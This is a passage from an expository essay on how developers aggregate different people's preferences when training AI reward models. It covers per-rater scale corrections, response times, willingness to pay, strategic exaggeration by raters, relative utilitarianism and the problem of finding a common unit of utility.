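For the coffee drinkers as a whole, Nash learning's distortion was 1.005, so it was almost as good as the best single lottery. But the group it served worst would have done better with coffees picked at random. When the researchers let training move further from the random starting point, Nash learning improved for the sample as a whole but got worse for older people, women and people with little expertise.

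These results assume that raters always choose the option they rated higher. With a β of 4, the worst-group figures for coffee were 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for Nash learning. The tests did not include an ordinary pooled reward model for comparison. The researchers also chose some groups because their preferences differed from the majority's, and this gives a method that takes groups into account more room to improve.

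Giving groups different answers also reduces the need to compare people. Each group's distortion is a ratio of two averages over the same people, so if the groups do not overlap, multiplying every utility in one group by ten changes none of the ratios. Within a group, the members' utilities still need a common unit. Both tests take that unit from the rating scale, and Brodkey and colleagues acknowledge the assumption that "equal rating increments represent equal, interpersonally comparable utility increments". If one person moves from a 2 to a 4 and another moves from a 4 to a 2, the calculation treats the gain and the loss as equal, even if the two people use the scale differently.

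## Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer

Besides asking raters which answer they prefer, developers can ask them to score each answer, measure how long they take to choose, or ask how much they would pay for the better answer. These methods can improve the measurement of one person's preferences. To compare two raters' preferences, a developer must also assume that the same score, response time or sum of money means the same strength of preference in both.

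### Scores out of 100

Suppose Ada scores the religious reply 90, the secular reply 30 and the practical reply 20. If equal gaps between scores represent equally strong preferences, the scores measure her cardinal utility.

Ben scores the secular reply 60 and the religious one 40. Ada's gap of 60 points is three times as large as his gap of 20, but her preference may not be three times as strong. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) lists this among the main doubts about survey scales, since "6 out of 10" may not mean the same thing to different people. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people chose their own scales for rating simulated robots. The number of grades varied widely, with an average of 6.2 and a standard deviation of 2.3 in one task. The paper warns against comparing the raw ratings of different raters.

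Economists who study happiness surveys have measured how differently people use rating scales. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked 3,358 people questions that should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. Two numbers per person described the differences well. A "shifter" moves all of a person's answers up or down, and a "stretcher" spreads them out or squeezes them together. People who used more of the scale for circles also tended to use more of it for their own well-being. Adjusting for scale use and random error reduced the variance in reported well-being by more than half.

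Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies a similar two-number correction to reward models. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, and the method has three steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's pooled choices.
2. For each rater, fit a straight line that predicts the rater's scores from the model's: score = slope × r(y) + offset.
3. Move each rater's slope and offset towards the average for all raters, and move them further when the rater has supplied few ratings.

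In the third step, the rater's own slope gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of slopes across raters and V is the variance of the error in this rater's estimate. (This τ is unrelated to the penalty in language-model training.) If the two variances are equal, the final slope lies halfway between the rater's own and the average.

Raj tested this on the chatbot ratings of 1,394 people from PRISM. Using one line for everyone gave a typical error of 25.5 points in predicting a person's score. PEBS reduced this to 23.3, or by 8.6%. Fitting a separate line to each person without the third step gave 23.7. On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, PEBS reduced the error by 9.7%. PEBS needs about five ratings from a person to predict better than the single line.

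Correcting the offsets alone reduced the PRISM error by 7.5%, while correcting the slopes alone reduced it by 0.7%. But averaging people's utilities requires only a common unit, which depends on the slopes and not the offsets, so most of PEBS's improvement doesn't help with averaging.

PEBS also takes the order of the replies from the pooled model. As long as a rater's slope is positive, the line predicts that the rater prefers whichever reply the pooled model scores higher. If the pooled model scores the religious reply higher, PEBS predicts that Ben prefers it too. PEBS therefore ordered 68.3% of pairs correctly, the same share as with a single line.

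### Habit or strength of feeling

PEBS predicts each person's scores. To combine scores from different people, a developer could invert each rater's line by subtracting the rater's offset from the score and dividing by the slope. If Ada's slope is three times Ben's, her 60-point gap is equivalent to 20 points on Ben's scale, and it cancels out his 20-point gap in the opposite direction.

Dividing by Ada's slope is fair if she spreads her scores widely out of habit. But if she cares three times as much as Ben does about the answers she gets, dividing would remove the difference that the developer wanted to measure. Her scores would be the same in either case, and PEBS was not designed to tell these explanations apart. The slopes also depend on how closely a person's scores follow the pooled model, so someone with strong but unusual tastes can get a small slope.

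Benjamin and colleagues likewise criticize the common practice of rescaling each person's answers to have the same spread, because it mixes up scale use with real differences. Their circles can help separate the two. If Ada also spreads her scores three times as widely when she judges circles, habit is the better explanation, since she presumably has no strong feelings about circles.

The developer must still assume that a rater uses the scale the same way for chatbot answers as for circles. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all topics, so questions about circles would miss the rest. Questions closer to the topic, such as asking everyone to rate the life of the same imaginary person, could capture more of the variation. But people may differ in how much they sympathise with that person, or may imagine the missing details differently.

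Even a perfect correction would only show that Ada and Ben use numbers in the same way. If both score a reply 100 because it is the best they can imagine, it may still do one of them more good than the other. This is Robbins's problem again, and having both of them rate a circle can't solve it, because the circle's darkness is a fact outside both of their minds.

### How long raters take

People usually decide faster when they have a stronger preference. One explanation is that they weigh reasons until the balance clearly favours one option, which happens sooner when the options differ more in value to them. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) work out what we can infer from this relationship.

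Response times could provide information about strength of preference that choices almost entirely lack. In an earlier example, people who would lose 6 from answer A and people who would lose 20 both rejected it nearly every time, so telling them apart by their choices would have taken around a million labels. Suppose someone with a preference of strength x takes 10/(1 + x) seconds to choose. Someone who would lose 6 then takes 1.4 seconds to reject A, and someone who would lose 20 takes 0.5 seconds. If we know the formula, we can calculate everyone's strength of preference from their response times.

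If we know only that people choose faster when their preferences are stronger, we can draw only conclusions that hold however unevenly the strength scale is stretched. Conclusions about average strength usually don't hold, because stretching can make a few large losses outweigh many small gains.

To compare people, a developer needs one formula that fits everyone, or a way to correct for the differences. If Ada takes three times as long as Ben to answer every question, she takes 4.3 seconds when her loss is 6, and a developer who applied Ben's formula would read it as a loss of 1.3. The developer could ask both of them an easy question first and adjust for their speed. As Benkert and colleagues point out, this fails if two groups answer the easy question equally fast but the main question confuses one group more.

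The same person also takes longer over harder choices. In an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, people choose instantly between a trip to Paris and the same trip plus one dollar, but hesitate between Paris and Rome. The first choice is quick because it is easy, even though the extra dollar hardly matters to them.

Benkert and colleagues used response times from a survey to test whether extra income adds less happiness as people grow richer, the central claim in the argument Robbins attacked. They found that the data were consistent with this claim, and they could clearly reject the opposite claim that extra income adds more. This is better evidence than happiness scores alone, which could level off at high incomes because of how people use the scale. But the test compares people with different incomes, so it assumes that response times reflect happiness in a similar way for rich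 and poor, and Robbins would ask how anyone could check that assumption.

### ResponseRank

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) groups choices by rater and text length, then ranks the choices within each group from fastest to slowest, so it doesn't compare response times across raters. It trains the reward model to score the chosen answer higher than the rejected one, with a larger gap for faster choices. If a group contains only one choice, this is the same as ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

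Suppose Ben takes 4 seconds to choose between the replies to the grieving user and 12 seconds to choose between two recipes. Ada takes 20 and 60 seconds. Both choose faster on the grief pair, so the method treats their preferences about it as stronger than their preferences about recipes. It ignores that Ada takes five times as long as Ben on each pair.

This is sensible, because Ada may just be a slow reader, but it also means the times provide no evidence about which of them cares more about the grief pair. The reward model must still give each reply a single score. If Ada and Ben chose the same recipe, their opposite choices on the grief pair have equal influence on the scores, even if the religious reply would upset Ben far more than the secular one would disappoint Ada.

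When the researchers simulated response times from known utilities, ResponseRank matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. The results with real response times were disappointing. For this test, the researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared chatbot answers, with four people judging each pair. They scored the models on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models recognise better answers.

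| Evidence of strength used in training | RewardBench 2 score |
| --- | --- |
| None (ordinary Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Rater's own description: "slight" or "clear" | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6 |

Recorded response times did no better than a random order, and both did worse than ignoring preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times were misleading because raters also had to answer other questions and justify their choices. A simpler task might give better results, so the experiment is stronger evidence against using these particular times than against using response times in general.

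Agreement among raters gave the best score, but it doesn't measure how strongly any one person prefers an answer. Agreement is high when everyone leans the same way, and low when half the raters love an answer and the other half hate it. A model trained on agreement learns to make large reward gaps where people agree. This may improve its accuracy on questions with a widely accepted answer, but it doesn't help decide whether Ada's preference should outweigh Ben's.

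### What raters would pay

Money is an attractive measure of how strongly raters prefer an answer because it has a clear unit, so £10 is twice as much as £5. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use it in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to solve a problem that arises even with one person's preferences.

Suppose one language model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another improves the style of an answer on a different prompt. Choices between answers to the same prompt show that both are improvements, but not which matters more. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only such choices can always find the best available model.

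The proof uses two possible sets of preferences. Both rank the answers to each prompt the same way, but one puts more weight on the medical prompt and the other on the style prompt. They produce the same labels, so any method must pick the same model in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them. The proof assumes that labels always match the underlying preference. If choices were random in the way the Bradley-Terry formula describes, their frequencies would contain some information about strength. Whitfill and Slocum reply that people would avoid an obvious spelling mistake about as reliably as a dangerous medical claim, and that most datasets have only one label per pair anyway.

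They therefore asked five labelers for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, and collected more than 25,000 bids. The labelers didn't actually pay. In one test, two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on bids picked a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone.

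In a more realistic test, the researchers trained one version of a small chatbot on bids and another on choices. The two versions favoured the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% of the time for bids and 51.1% for choices. When the researchers weighted each case by the size of the bid, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The version trained on choices did better on matters of style. Training on bids therefore seems to emphasise the differences that labelers consider important, which is good evidence that bids measure the relative strength of one person's preferences.

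The theorem, however, is about a single set of preferences. Whitfill and Slocum interpret these as the developer's own and state that they are not combining the preferences of different people. Their result shows that choices are not enough even without comparing people, but it doesn't show that money makes the strength of two people's preferences comparable.

### A rich rater and a poor one

In the earlier tax example, Ada earned £20,000, Ben earned £100,000 and each person's utility was the logarithm of income. Suppose these utilities are on a common scale, and that getting the reply they prefer would add 0.001 to each person's utility. Ada and Ben then care equally about which reply they get, but Ada would pay up to 20,000 × (1 − e^(−0.001)), or about £20, for the one she prefers, and Ben would pay up to about £100.

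If Cleo also earns £20,000 and cares as much as Ada, the bids total £40 for the religious reply and £100 for the secular one. The secular reply therefore wins, although it gives one person what they want instead of two. Ben's bid is larger because a pound matters less to him.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's bids by the standard deviation of their bids. This is harmless when there is only one set of preferences, but with several people it determines how much each person's preferences count relative to the others'. If Ben's bids are five times as large as Ada's on every prompt, dividing makes them equal, which is right if he bids more only because he is richer. But if they had the same income and he cared five times as much about every answer, his bids would also be about five times as large, and dividing would erase a real difference. Dividing scores by a rater's slope has the same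 weakness.

Gerasimou (2020), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, tries to avoid using amounts. In one of his examples, a football fan values tickets to three matches at $2,000, $1,500 and $800, while another values the same tickets at $100, $40 and $20. A third fan prefers the last match, so the first two compete for the best ticket. Giving it to the first fan produces a higher total dollar value, because moving from the second-best match to the best is worth $500 to that fan and only $60 to the other. Gerasimou instead compares this step with each fan's step from the third-best match to the second-best. It is the smaller step for the first fan ($500 against $700) but the larger one for the second ($60 against $20), so his rule gives the ticket to the second fan.

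This prevents the richer fan from winning through wealth alone. People may also find it easier to rank improvements than to put numbers on them. The rule still needs an assumption about how to compare people, as Gerasimou acknowledges. It treats a step as more important to whoever ranks it higher among their own steps, even if the second fan barely cares about football.

### Compensating the losers

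The compensation test that Arrow rejected was an attempt to use money without comparing people's satisfactions. Nicholas Kaldor proposed it in 1939 in response to Robbins and Harrod's debate over whether economists could recommend repealing the Corn Laws, Britain's nineteenth-century taxes on imported grain. Under his test, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Under a version by the economist John Hicks, a change is an improvement if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give it up.

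Suppose the chatbot currently gives the religious reply and the developer considers switching to the secular one. Ada and Cleo would each need about £20 in compensation, and Ben would pay up to £100 for the switch. He could give each of them £25 and still be better off, so the switch passes Kaldor's test.

If Ben actually pays, all three people are better off, so nobody has to decide whether his gain is larger than the others' losses. If he doesn't pay, his utility rises by 0.001 and theirs falls by 0.002 in total. The switch passes the test in both cases, because the test requires only that compensation be possible.

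Critics objected that a payment nobody makes doesn't help the losers. Kaldor thought whether to pay was a political question outside economics. But someone who recommends the switch without payment because Ben's £100 gain exceeds the other two people's £40 loss is treating a pound of his gain as equal to a pound of their loss, which is a comparison between people that favours the rich.

A developer who wanted to avoid comparing the strength of different people's preferences would therefore have to actually compensate the users whom training made worse off, perhaps by charging them less. The developer would need to know who those users are, but pooled labels don't record who gave them, and many users never label anything. Training also changes the answers to many prompts, so each user's loss would depend on everything they might ask. Users would have to report their own losses, and they would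 have a reason to exaggerate because larger reported losses would earn larger payments.

### The incentive to exaggerate

Raters who care about the outcome have an incentive to exaggerate whenever stated strength affects training. Suppose raters state how much they prefer the religious reply to the secular one on a scale from −100 to 100, and their honest answers are 20 for Ada, 10 for Cleo and −60 for Ben. The average is −10, so the secular reply wins. If Ada claims 100 instead, the average is about 17 and the religious reply wins. If all three exaggerate to the ends of the scale, the average is about 33, and the reply that wins is the one most raters prefer, as in a majority vote.

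Raters can already gain influence by exaggerating when their choices are pooled, but they have to choose the same way repeatedly to appear certain. When they rate how strongly they prefer an answer, they can exaggerate with a single false rating. Rescaling each person's ratings to the same spread removes the advantage of exaggerating everything equally, but a rater can still give an extreme rating on one prompt and mild ratings on all the others. Users and campaigners who care about what a chatbot says have more reason to do this than contractors paid by the hour, who may have little.

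In experiments that trained a language model for both harmlessness and humour, *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) found that groups could benefit from misreporting their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a method as strategyproof if no rater can expect to get a model they like better by labelling according to false preferences, whatever the other raters do. A weaker version of the definition allows gains from lying up to a small fixed limit.

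Methods that ask people how strong their preferences are without giving them a reason to lie are hard to find. Gerasimou starts with a way of allocating goods in which people have no reason to lie about their order of preference, and shows that this is no longer true when the method also uses reports of how strong their preferences are.

One proposed remedy is to use the median rating instead of the average. In the example, the median is Cleo's 10 if everyone rates honestly. Ada can't raise it by claiming 100, and Ben can't lower it by claiming −100. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) explains that lying never helps a rater whose only goal is to bring the median closer to their own true rating.

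The median achieves this by ignoring how extreme the other ratings are. With an odd number of raters and two replies, the median is positive exactly when a majority prefers the religious reply. Ben's honest −60 then counts no more than −1 would, so the developer gets the same winner as in a majority vote, despite having asked about strength of preference.

The guarantee also fails when raters want their preferred answer to win. Suppose three raters score answers A and B separately, and the developer chooses the answer with the higher median. The first rater honestly gives A 70 and B 60, the second gives them 50 and 40, and the third gives them 55 and 90. The medians are 55 for A and 60 for B, so B wins. If the first rater lowers B's score to 0, B's median falls to 40 and A wins.

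## Choosing a common unit of utility

Raters' scores, response times and bids do not determine how many units of Ada's utility equal one unit of Ben's. A developer could instead choose this ratio openly and give reasons for it. The best-known method is to scale everyone's utilities to the same range.

### The same range for everyone

Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then ranks options by the sum. If u is the utility function that a person's choices between gambles reveal, the rescaled utility of option x is

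(u(x) − u(worst))/(u(best) − u(worst)).

Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by ten, so his arbitrary unit cancels. His choice consistency also multiplies his utilities, so it cancels too. The developer still needs to know which labels are Ben's.

In the example that illustrated Harsanyi's theorem, Ada's and Ben's utilities already run from 0 to 1. Ada's are 1 for the religious reply, 0.25 for the secular one and 0 for the practical one, and Ben's are 0.1, 1 and 0. The totals are 1.10 for the religious reply and 1.25 for the secular one, so relative utilitarianism picks the secular reply.

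Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived this rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. They quote Arrow's remark that his independence condition must be dropped if comparisons between people are to be based on preferences alone. He reasoned that any evidence that Ada prefers one reply to another more strongly than Ben does must come from how each of them compares those two replies with others. Dhillon and Mertens therefore drop mainly the part of the condition that requires the group's ranking to ignore changes in strength of preference.

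### The argument for an equal say

Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule by adding one condition to Harsanyi's. They measure the strength of a preference by an equivalent change in probability. Ada's preference between two replies has a strength of 0.3 if getting the better one instead of the worse one is worth as much to her as a 30-percentage-point rise in the chance of getting her favourite reply instead of her least favourite. The added condition is that the social ranking must tie two options when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between them and everyone else is indifferent.

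Harsanyi's theorem already makes the social ranking a weighted sum of individual utilities. If Ada gains 0.3 and Ben loses 0.3, a tie requires 0.3 times Ada's weight to equal 0.3 times Ben's, so their weights are equal. Repeating this for every pair makes all the weights equal. The proof assumes that for each person there are two prospects that only that person cares about, which requires more options than people. A language model can easily meet that requirement on the number of options, since it can write far more answers than it has raters.

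In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (2017), Börgers and Choo examine what the rule excludes. Under one of their axioms, the exchange rate between Ada and Ben may depend only on their preferences. This rules out giving Ben extra weight because his preferences are unusual, as a way to protect minorities. Another axiom, anonymity, rules out giving him extra weight because of who he is. A developer who accepts both axioms cannot follow the InstructGPT researchers' suggestion to give more weight to raters from an affected minority. Börgers and Choo offer the axioms as a description of how a planner might choose, not as a recommendation.

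*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) points out that equal ranges also prevent anyone from overshadowing the others by reporting enormous utilities. But people can still gain by lying about the options between their best and worst. If Ada claims that the secular reply is as bad for her as the practical one, the secular reply's total falls from 1.25 to 1.00 and the religious reply wins with 1.10.

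### Why the range is a doubtful unit

The weights depend on which options are available. Suppose two raters judge answers A and B, and each gets a utility of 1 from their favourite and 0 from the other. The answers tie. Now add answer C, which is worth −3 to the first rater and 0 to the second:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First rater's utility | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Second rater's utility | 0 | 1 | 0 |
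| First rater, rescaled | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Second rater, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rescaled total | 1 | 1.75 | 0 |

B now wins by 1.75 to 1, although neither rater prefers C to anything or has changed their mind about A and B. The first rater strongly dislikes C, so the difference between A and B takes up only a quarter of that rater's range. That rater therefore has less influence over the choice between A and B, which has nothing to do with C.

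*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) notes that Arrow saw this problem in 1951. The paper's own measure sets each person's range using only options for which no alternative is better for somebody and worse for nobody. This excludes C and restores the tie. But if C were worth 1.1 to the second rater instead of 0, it would be included again, and B would win by about 1.66 to 1.

A language model can produce any number of terrible answers, so a developer has to decide which ones set the range. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes the method more loosely, as giving a "good" option a utility of 1 and a "bad" one a utility of 0, where these are usually but not always the best and worst. A developer could fix two reference replies for each prompt, such as a competent answer and an insulting one, and ignore all other extremes. This would stop the weights from shifting, but the developer would be stipulating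 that everyone gains equally from getting the competent answer instead of the insulting one. List's proposal likewise equates people's gains between two chosen conditions.

Amartya Sen objected that equal ranges make people with little at stake count as much as people with a lot at stake. The effect is largest when there are only two answers. Each rater's favourite then gets 1 and the other answer gets 0, so relative utilitarianism is a majority vote. In the earlier example, 60 raters preferred A with an expressed strength of 0.5 and 40 preferred B with a strength of 2. With equal ranges, A wins by 60 to 40, even if each minority rater really cares four times as much.

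Karni and Weymark accept that their method treats people "as if they all have the same capacities for achieving well-being", whether or not they do. They defend this as an ethical principle and cite Robbins, who was willing in 1938 to assume equal capacities for satisfaction. But people with equal capacities may still have unequal stakes in a particular choice. Ada may be grieving, for example, while Ben is only curious about what the chatbot will say.

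The assumption supports equal ranges over everything a chatbot might do for a person better than equal ranges over the replies to one prompt. Under the wider range, a rater who cared mainly about grief would have most of their influence on prompts about grief. To use this range, the developer would have to know how much each rater cares about one prompt compared with another. Choices between replies to the same prompt are poor evidence of that, so Whitfill and Slocum collected bids.

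### A good that everyone values equally

Luce and Raiffa (1957) remarked that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to find how their units of utility are related. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) try to supply one. They call a set of utility functions comparable if there is a good such that adding t units of it raises everyone's utility by exactly t, wherever they start.

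Money is the simplest case. Suppose each person's utility is the money they have plus a number that depends on the reply they get:

utility = money + v(reply).

Economists call this form quasilinear. An extra pound adds 1 to anyone's utility, however much money they already have. If v is 20 higher for Ada's favourite reply than for the alternative, and 100 higher for Ben's, both differences are in pounds, and Ben's preference is five times as strong in that unit.

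A good can serve as a unit only if adding the same amount of it to two options never reverses anyone's preference between them. Pounds fail this test in the earlier tax example, where utility was the logarithm of income and getting the right reply added 0.001. Ada would rather have £20,021 and the secular reply than £20,000 and the religious one, because the religious reply is worth only about £20 to her. If we add £2,000 to both options, the religious reply is worth about £22 to her, so she prefers the option that includes it.

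A proportional rise in income passes the test, because a 1% rise adds the same amount to the logarithm of everyone's income. In this unit, Ada, Ben and Cleo each have a preference worth about 0.1% of their income, so the religious reply wins by two to one. If we count in pounds instead, Ben's £100 outweighs the other two people's £40.

Caradonna and Raines give an example in which the two ways of counting lead to different choices of tax. Three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and the richest spends 80% of its income on the first of two goods. A government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. If we measure losses in proportional rises in consumption, the total loss is 0.65 from taxing the first good and 0.88 from taxing the second, so the first tax is better. If we measure each household's utility by the money it would need at fixed prices to be equally well off, the total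 loss is 1.55 from the first tax and 1.31 from the second, so the second looks better. The money measures have no common unit in this example, so their sum has no consistent interpretation.

Caradonna and Raines prove that once people's utilities share a unit, a planner who uses it to compare gains, and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions in their strengthened form, must rank options by total utility. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved a similar theorem in 1977 by assuming that units were comparable. Caradonna and Raines explain when that assumption is consistent with people's preferences, but they don't claim that equal numbers correspond to equal feelings.

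The choice of good also remains open. For example, a good could raise Ada's income by 1% whenever it raises Ben's by 2%. Everyone wants more of it, and it never reverses a preference, so it is as valid a choice as equal percentage rises. But for it to add the same amount to both people's utilities, we have to halve Ben's.

### Three familiar rules, three units

When the options are gambles, the common good can be a shift in probability. Ada and Ben both like the practical reply least, so both gain when the chatbot gives it less often. Moving one percentage point of probability from the practical reply to the religious one raises Ada's expected utility by 0.01 and Ben's by 0.001. For this shift to add the same amount to both people's utilities, we have to multiply Ben's by ten. Other shifts imply other weights:

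| Where the probability goes | Ada's weight | Ben's weight | Religious total | Secular total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All to the religious reply | 1 | 10 | 2.00 | 10.25 |
| All to the secular reply | 4 | 1 | 4.10 | 2.00 |
| 5/11 to the religious reply, 6/11 to the secular one | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 2.12 |

Using the religious reply as the unit makes the secular reply win by a wide margin. Ben gets so little from the religious reply that he would need a large amount of it to make up for losing the secular one, so his preference looks very strong in this unit. Using the secular reply as the unit has the opposite effect.

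Every row gives a weighted sum of the kind in Harsanyi's theorem. Caradonna and Raines explain that the theorem leaves the weights open because many different shifts in probability can serve as the unit. The last row has equal weights, so it is relative utilitarianism. In their example, the options are sums of money, and everyone agrees on the best and the worst. Relative utilitarianism then corresponds to using a shift of probability from the smallest sum to the largest as the unit. Ada and Ben disagree about the best reply, so their unit has to be a mixture.

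The Nash product multiplies people's gains over the worst option instead of adding them. Its unit is a change that raises the probability of every reply except the worst in the same proportion. If the worst reply has a utility of 0 for everyone, raising all the other probabilities by 10% raises each person's expected utility by 10%, so the logarithm of that utility rises by the same amount for everyone. Ranking options by the sum of these logarithms gives the same order as ranking them by the product.

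The Nash product favours compromise. Always giving the secular reply yields a product of 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, and always giving the religious one yields 1 × 0.1 = 0.10. The model that maximises the product gives the religious reply 39% of the time and the secular one 61% of the time, for a product of 0.35. Under relative utilitarianism, the best model would give the secular reply every time.

The Nash product needs no weights, since multiplying Ben's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves their ranking unchanged. But it does depend on which outcome is set to zero. If the chatbot could also give an insulting reply worth −1 to both people, the insult would become the worst option and therefore the new zero, and the best share for the religious reply would fall from 39% to 28%.

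Caradonna and Raines prove that when people's preferences over gambles are varied enough, the only common units are shifts of probability, proportional changes like the Nash product's, and combinations of the two. This partly answers Sen and Weymark's objection that Harsanyi had no reason to add von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities instead of, say, their squares. Those utilities can be measured in a common unit, and so can their logarithms, but most other transformations can't. The result doesn't establish which unit is fair, though, and the table shows that the choice can change which reply wins.

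### Looking for a common good in the labels

A common good exists only if some change would please everyone. When the religious and secular replies are the only options, no shift in probability pleases both Ada and Ben, so none can serve as a unit. The practical reply made comparison possible only because both of them disliked it, so a shift in probability away from it could please them both.

A developer could measure preferences in units of something every rater wants, such as fewer factual mistakes. If some pairs of replies differ in both religious content and accuracy, Ada's labels might show that she would accept up to three extra mistakes to get the religious reply, and Ben's that he would accept one to get the secular reply. Measured in mistakes, Ada's preference would be three times as strong as Ben's. These trade-offs do not depend on how consistently either of them chooses, because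 consistency multiplies the effects of mistakes and religious content by the same factor.

The developer can't get these numbers from pooled labels, which show only how mistakes change the overall share of raters who choose a reply. That share combines Ada's and Ben's trade-offs with how consistently each of them chooses. The developer would have to record who gave each label.

Even then, a mistake may not matter equally to everyone. If Ben is a fact-checker who minds each mistake six times as much as Ada does, his preference is twice as strong as hers, rather than a third as strong as it appears when measured in mistakes. Using mistakes as the unit assumes that such differences do not exist or should not count. This assumption is easier to discuss than a weight hidden in a fitted model, but preference labels cannot confirm it.

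### Rough weights instead of exact ones

Some comparisons between people do not need an exact exchange rate. Sen asked in 1970 whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) describes how Sen developed this idea into a method called partial comparability. We choose a range of acceptable weights on people's utilities instead of a single set, and rank one option above another only if its weighted total is higher for every set in the range. This method ranks some pairs of options that people disagree about, but it can leave other pairs unranked.

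Suppose we take the original expressed strengths as utilities in the example with 60 majority and 40 minority raters. The majority would gain 60 × 0.5 = 30 from answer A, and the minority would gain 40 × 2 = 80 from answer B. B has the higher total as long as each majority rater counts less than 80/30, or about 2.67, times as much as each minority rater. Anyone who thinks no rater's unit is worth more than twice another's can conclude that B is better without choosing exact weights.

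Pooling can fall outside this range. When everyone in that example became ten times as consistent, A won because pooling then gave each majority rater's unit of utility nearly four times the weight of each minority rater's.

The limit of 2.67 depends on treating expressed strengths as utilities. If the majority raters were in a hurry and their consistency was a third of the minority's, the ratio of their utilities to the minority's would be three times the ratio of expressed strengths, and A would be the better answer. A sensible range of weights therefore has to allow for differences in how carefully people choose.

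For Ada and Ben, the religious reply has the higher total only if Ada's weight is more than 1.2 times Ben's. If that ratio can be anywhere from one half to two, their disagreement remains unresolved. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) describes two interpretations of such a range. One is that an exact comparison exists but we don't know it, in which case more research might narrow the range. The other is that only rough comparisons have any meaning, in which case no research could settle the matter.

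Pivato shows that even weak assumptions about comparability can rule out most of the options that unanimity leaves open. He also observes that many public decisions, such as whether to move wealth from the extremely rich to the desperately poor, need only crude comparisons. Disputes over the tone of a chatbot's reply seldom involve such unequal stakes, so partial comparability will probably leave more of them unsettled.

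A reward model has to score every answer, including those the method leaves unranked. With two groups of raters, the developer could calculate each answer's total at both ends of the range of weights and train only on pairs where the same answer has the higher total at both ends. The model would then keep its starting behaviour on the disputed pairs, except where training on the other pairs changes it through shared parameters. This still favours whichever group prefers the starting model's behaviour.

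### How two recent studies scale welfare

Two studies from 2026 calculate total welfare across the people whose preferences train a model. In August, Wojtowicz and colleagues used people's choices about how to allocate kidneys and donated food, whom to save in trolley problems and which chatbot reply was better. They fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and added up the fitted utilities.

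Each person's utilities are therefore measured in units of the noise in their own choices, as in Edgeworth's proposal to count noticeable steps. The researchers also penalised large fitted values. The penalty shrinks utilities more for people who supplied fewer labels, so their preferences tend to count for less.

They then measured how much total welfare a model loses if it settles each question by drawing a person at random and following that person's preference. Compared with the model that maximises total utility, the loss was 15.7% for kidneys, 26.0% for chatbot replies, 31.0% for food and 41.8% for trolley problems. This lottery uses only the direction of each person's preference, so rescaling someone's utilities would not change how it chooses, though it could change the measured loss.

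This effect can be large, as in the example of the 60 and 40 raters. The study measures welfare as the gain over choosing between the two answers at random. The lottery picks A 60% of the time. With the original strengths as utilities, B is the better answer, so the lottery does worse than random choice and loses 120% of the possible gain. If each majority rater counts three times as much, A is the better answer, and the same lottery loses 80% of the possible gain.

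Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the lottery can lose nearly all of the possible gain when a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority has a weak preference the other way. They found no such pattern in their data, but it would be hard to see in these units if the people who cared most did not also choose most consistently.

The researchers tested whether their results depend on the shape of people's utilities by letting the value of a feature of an answer rise at an increasing or decreasing rate. Ignoring this curvature reduced welfare by at most 4.0%. The test did not vary the exchange rate between people, so it is not evidence that the exchange rate is harmless.

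The researchers' limits on harm depend less on the exchange rate between people's utilities. One limit requires that nobody be worse off than under random choice, and another that nobody lose more than 5% of the most they could gain. Multiplying a person's utilities by ten doesn't change whether the model meets either limit for that person. A third limit sets the same numerical floor for everyone, so it does require a common unit. The researchers report that, under both the 5% limit and the common floor, a few people whose limits were binding accounted for nearly all of the welfare loss that one person's participation caused others. This is modest evidence that the pattern does not depend on the unit, although the models still maximised a sum of utilities within those limits.

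*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) avoids the problem of units by measuring how accurately the training data represent each person, not how much each person gains from the trained model's answers. It studies developers who can afford human labels for only some comparisons and let an AI model guess the rest. The paper defines a person's utility as 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent that person, so everyone's utility runs from 0 to 1. If the AI model gives an 80% chance to the reply that Ben chooses, the squared error is 0.2², or 0.04. An error about a preference that Ben hardly cares about counts as much as an equal error about one that matters deeply to Ada.

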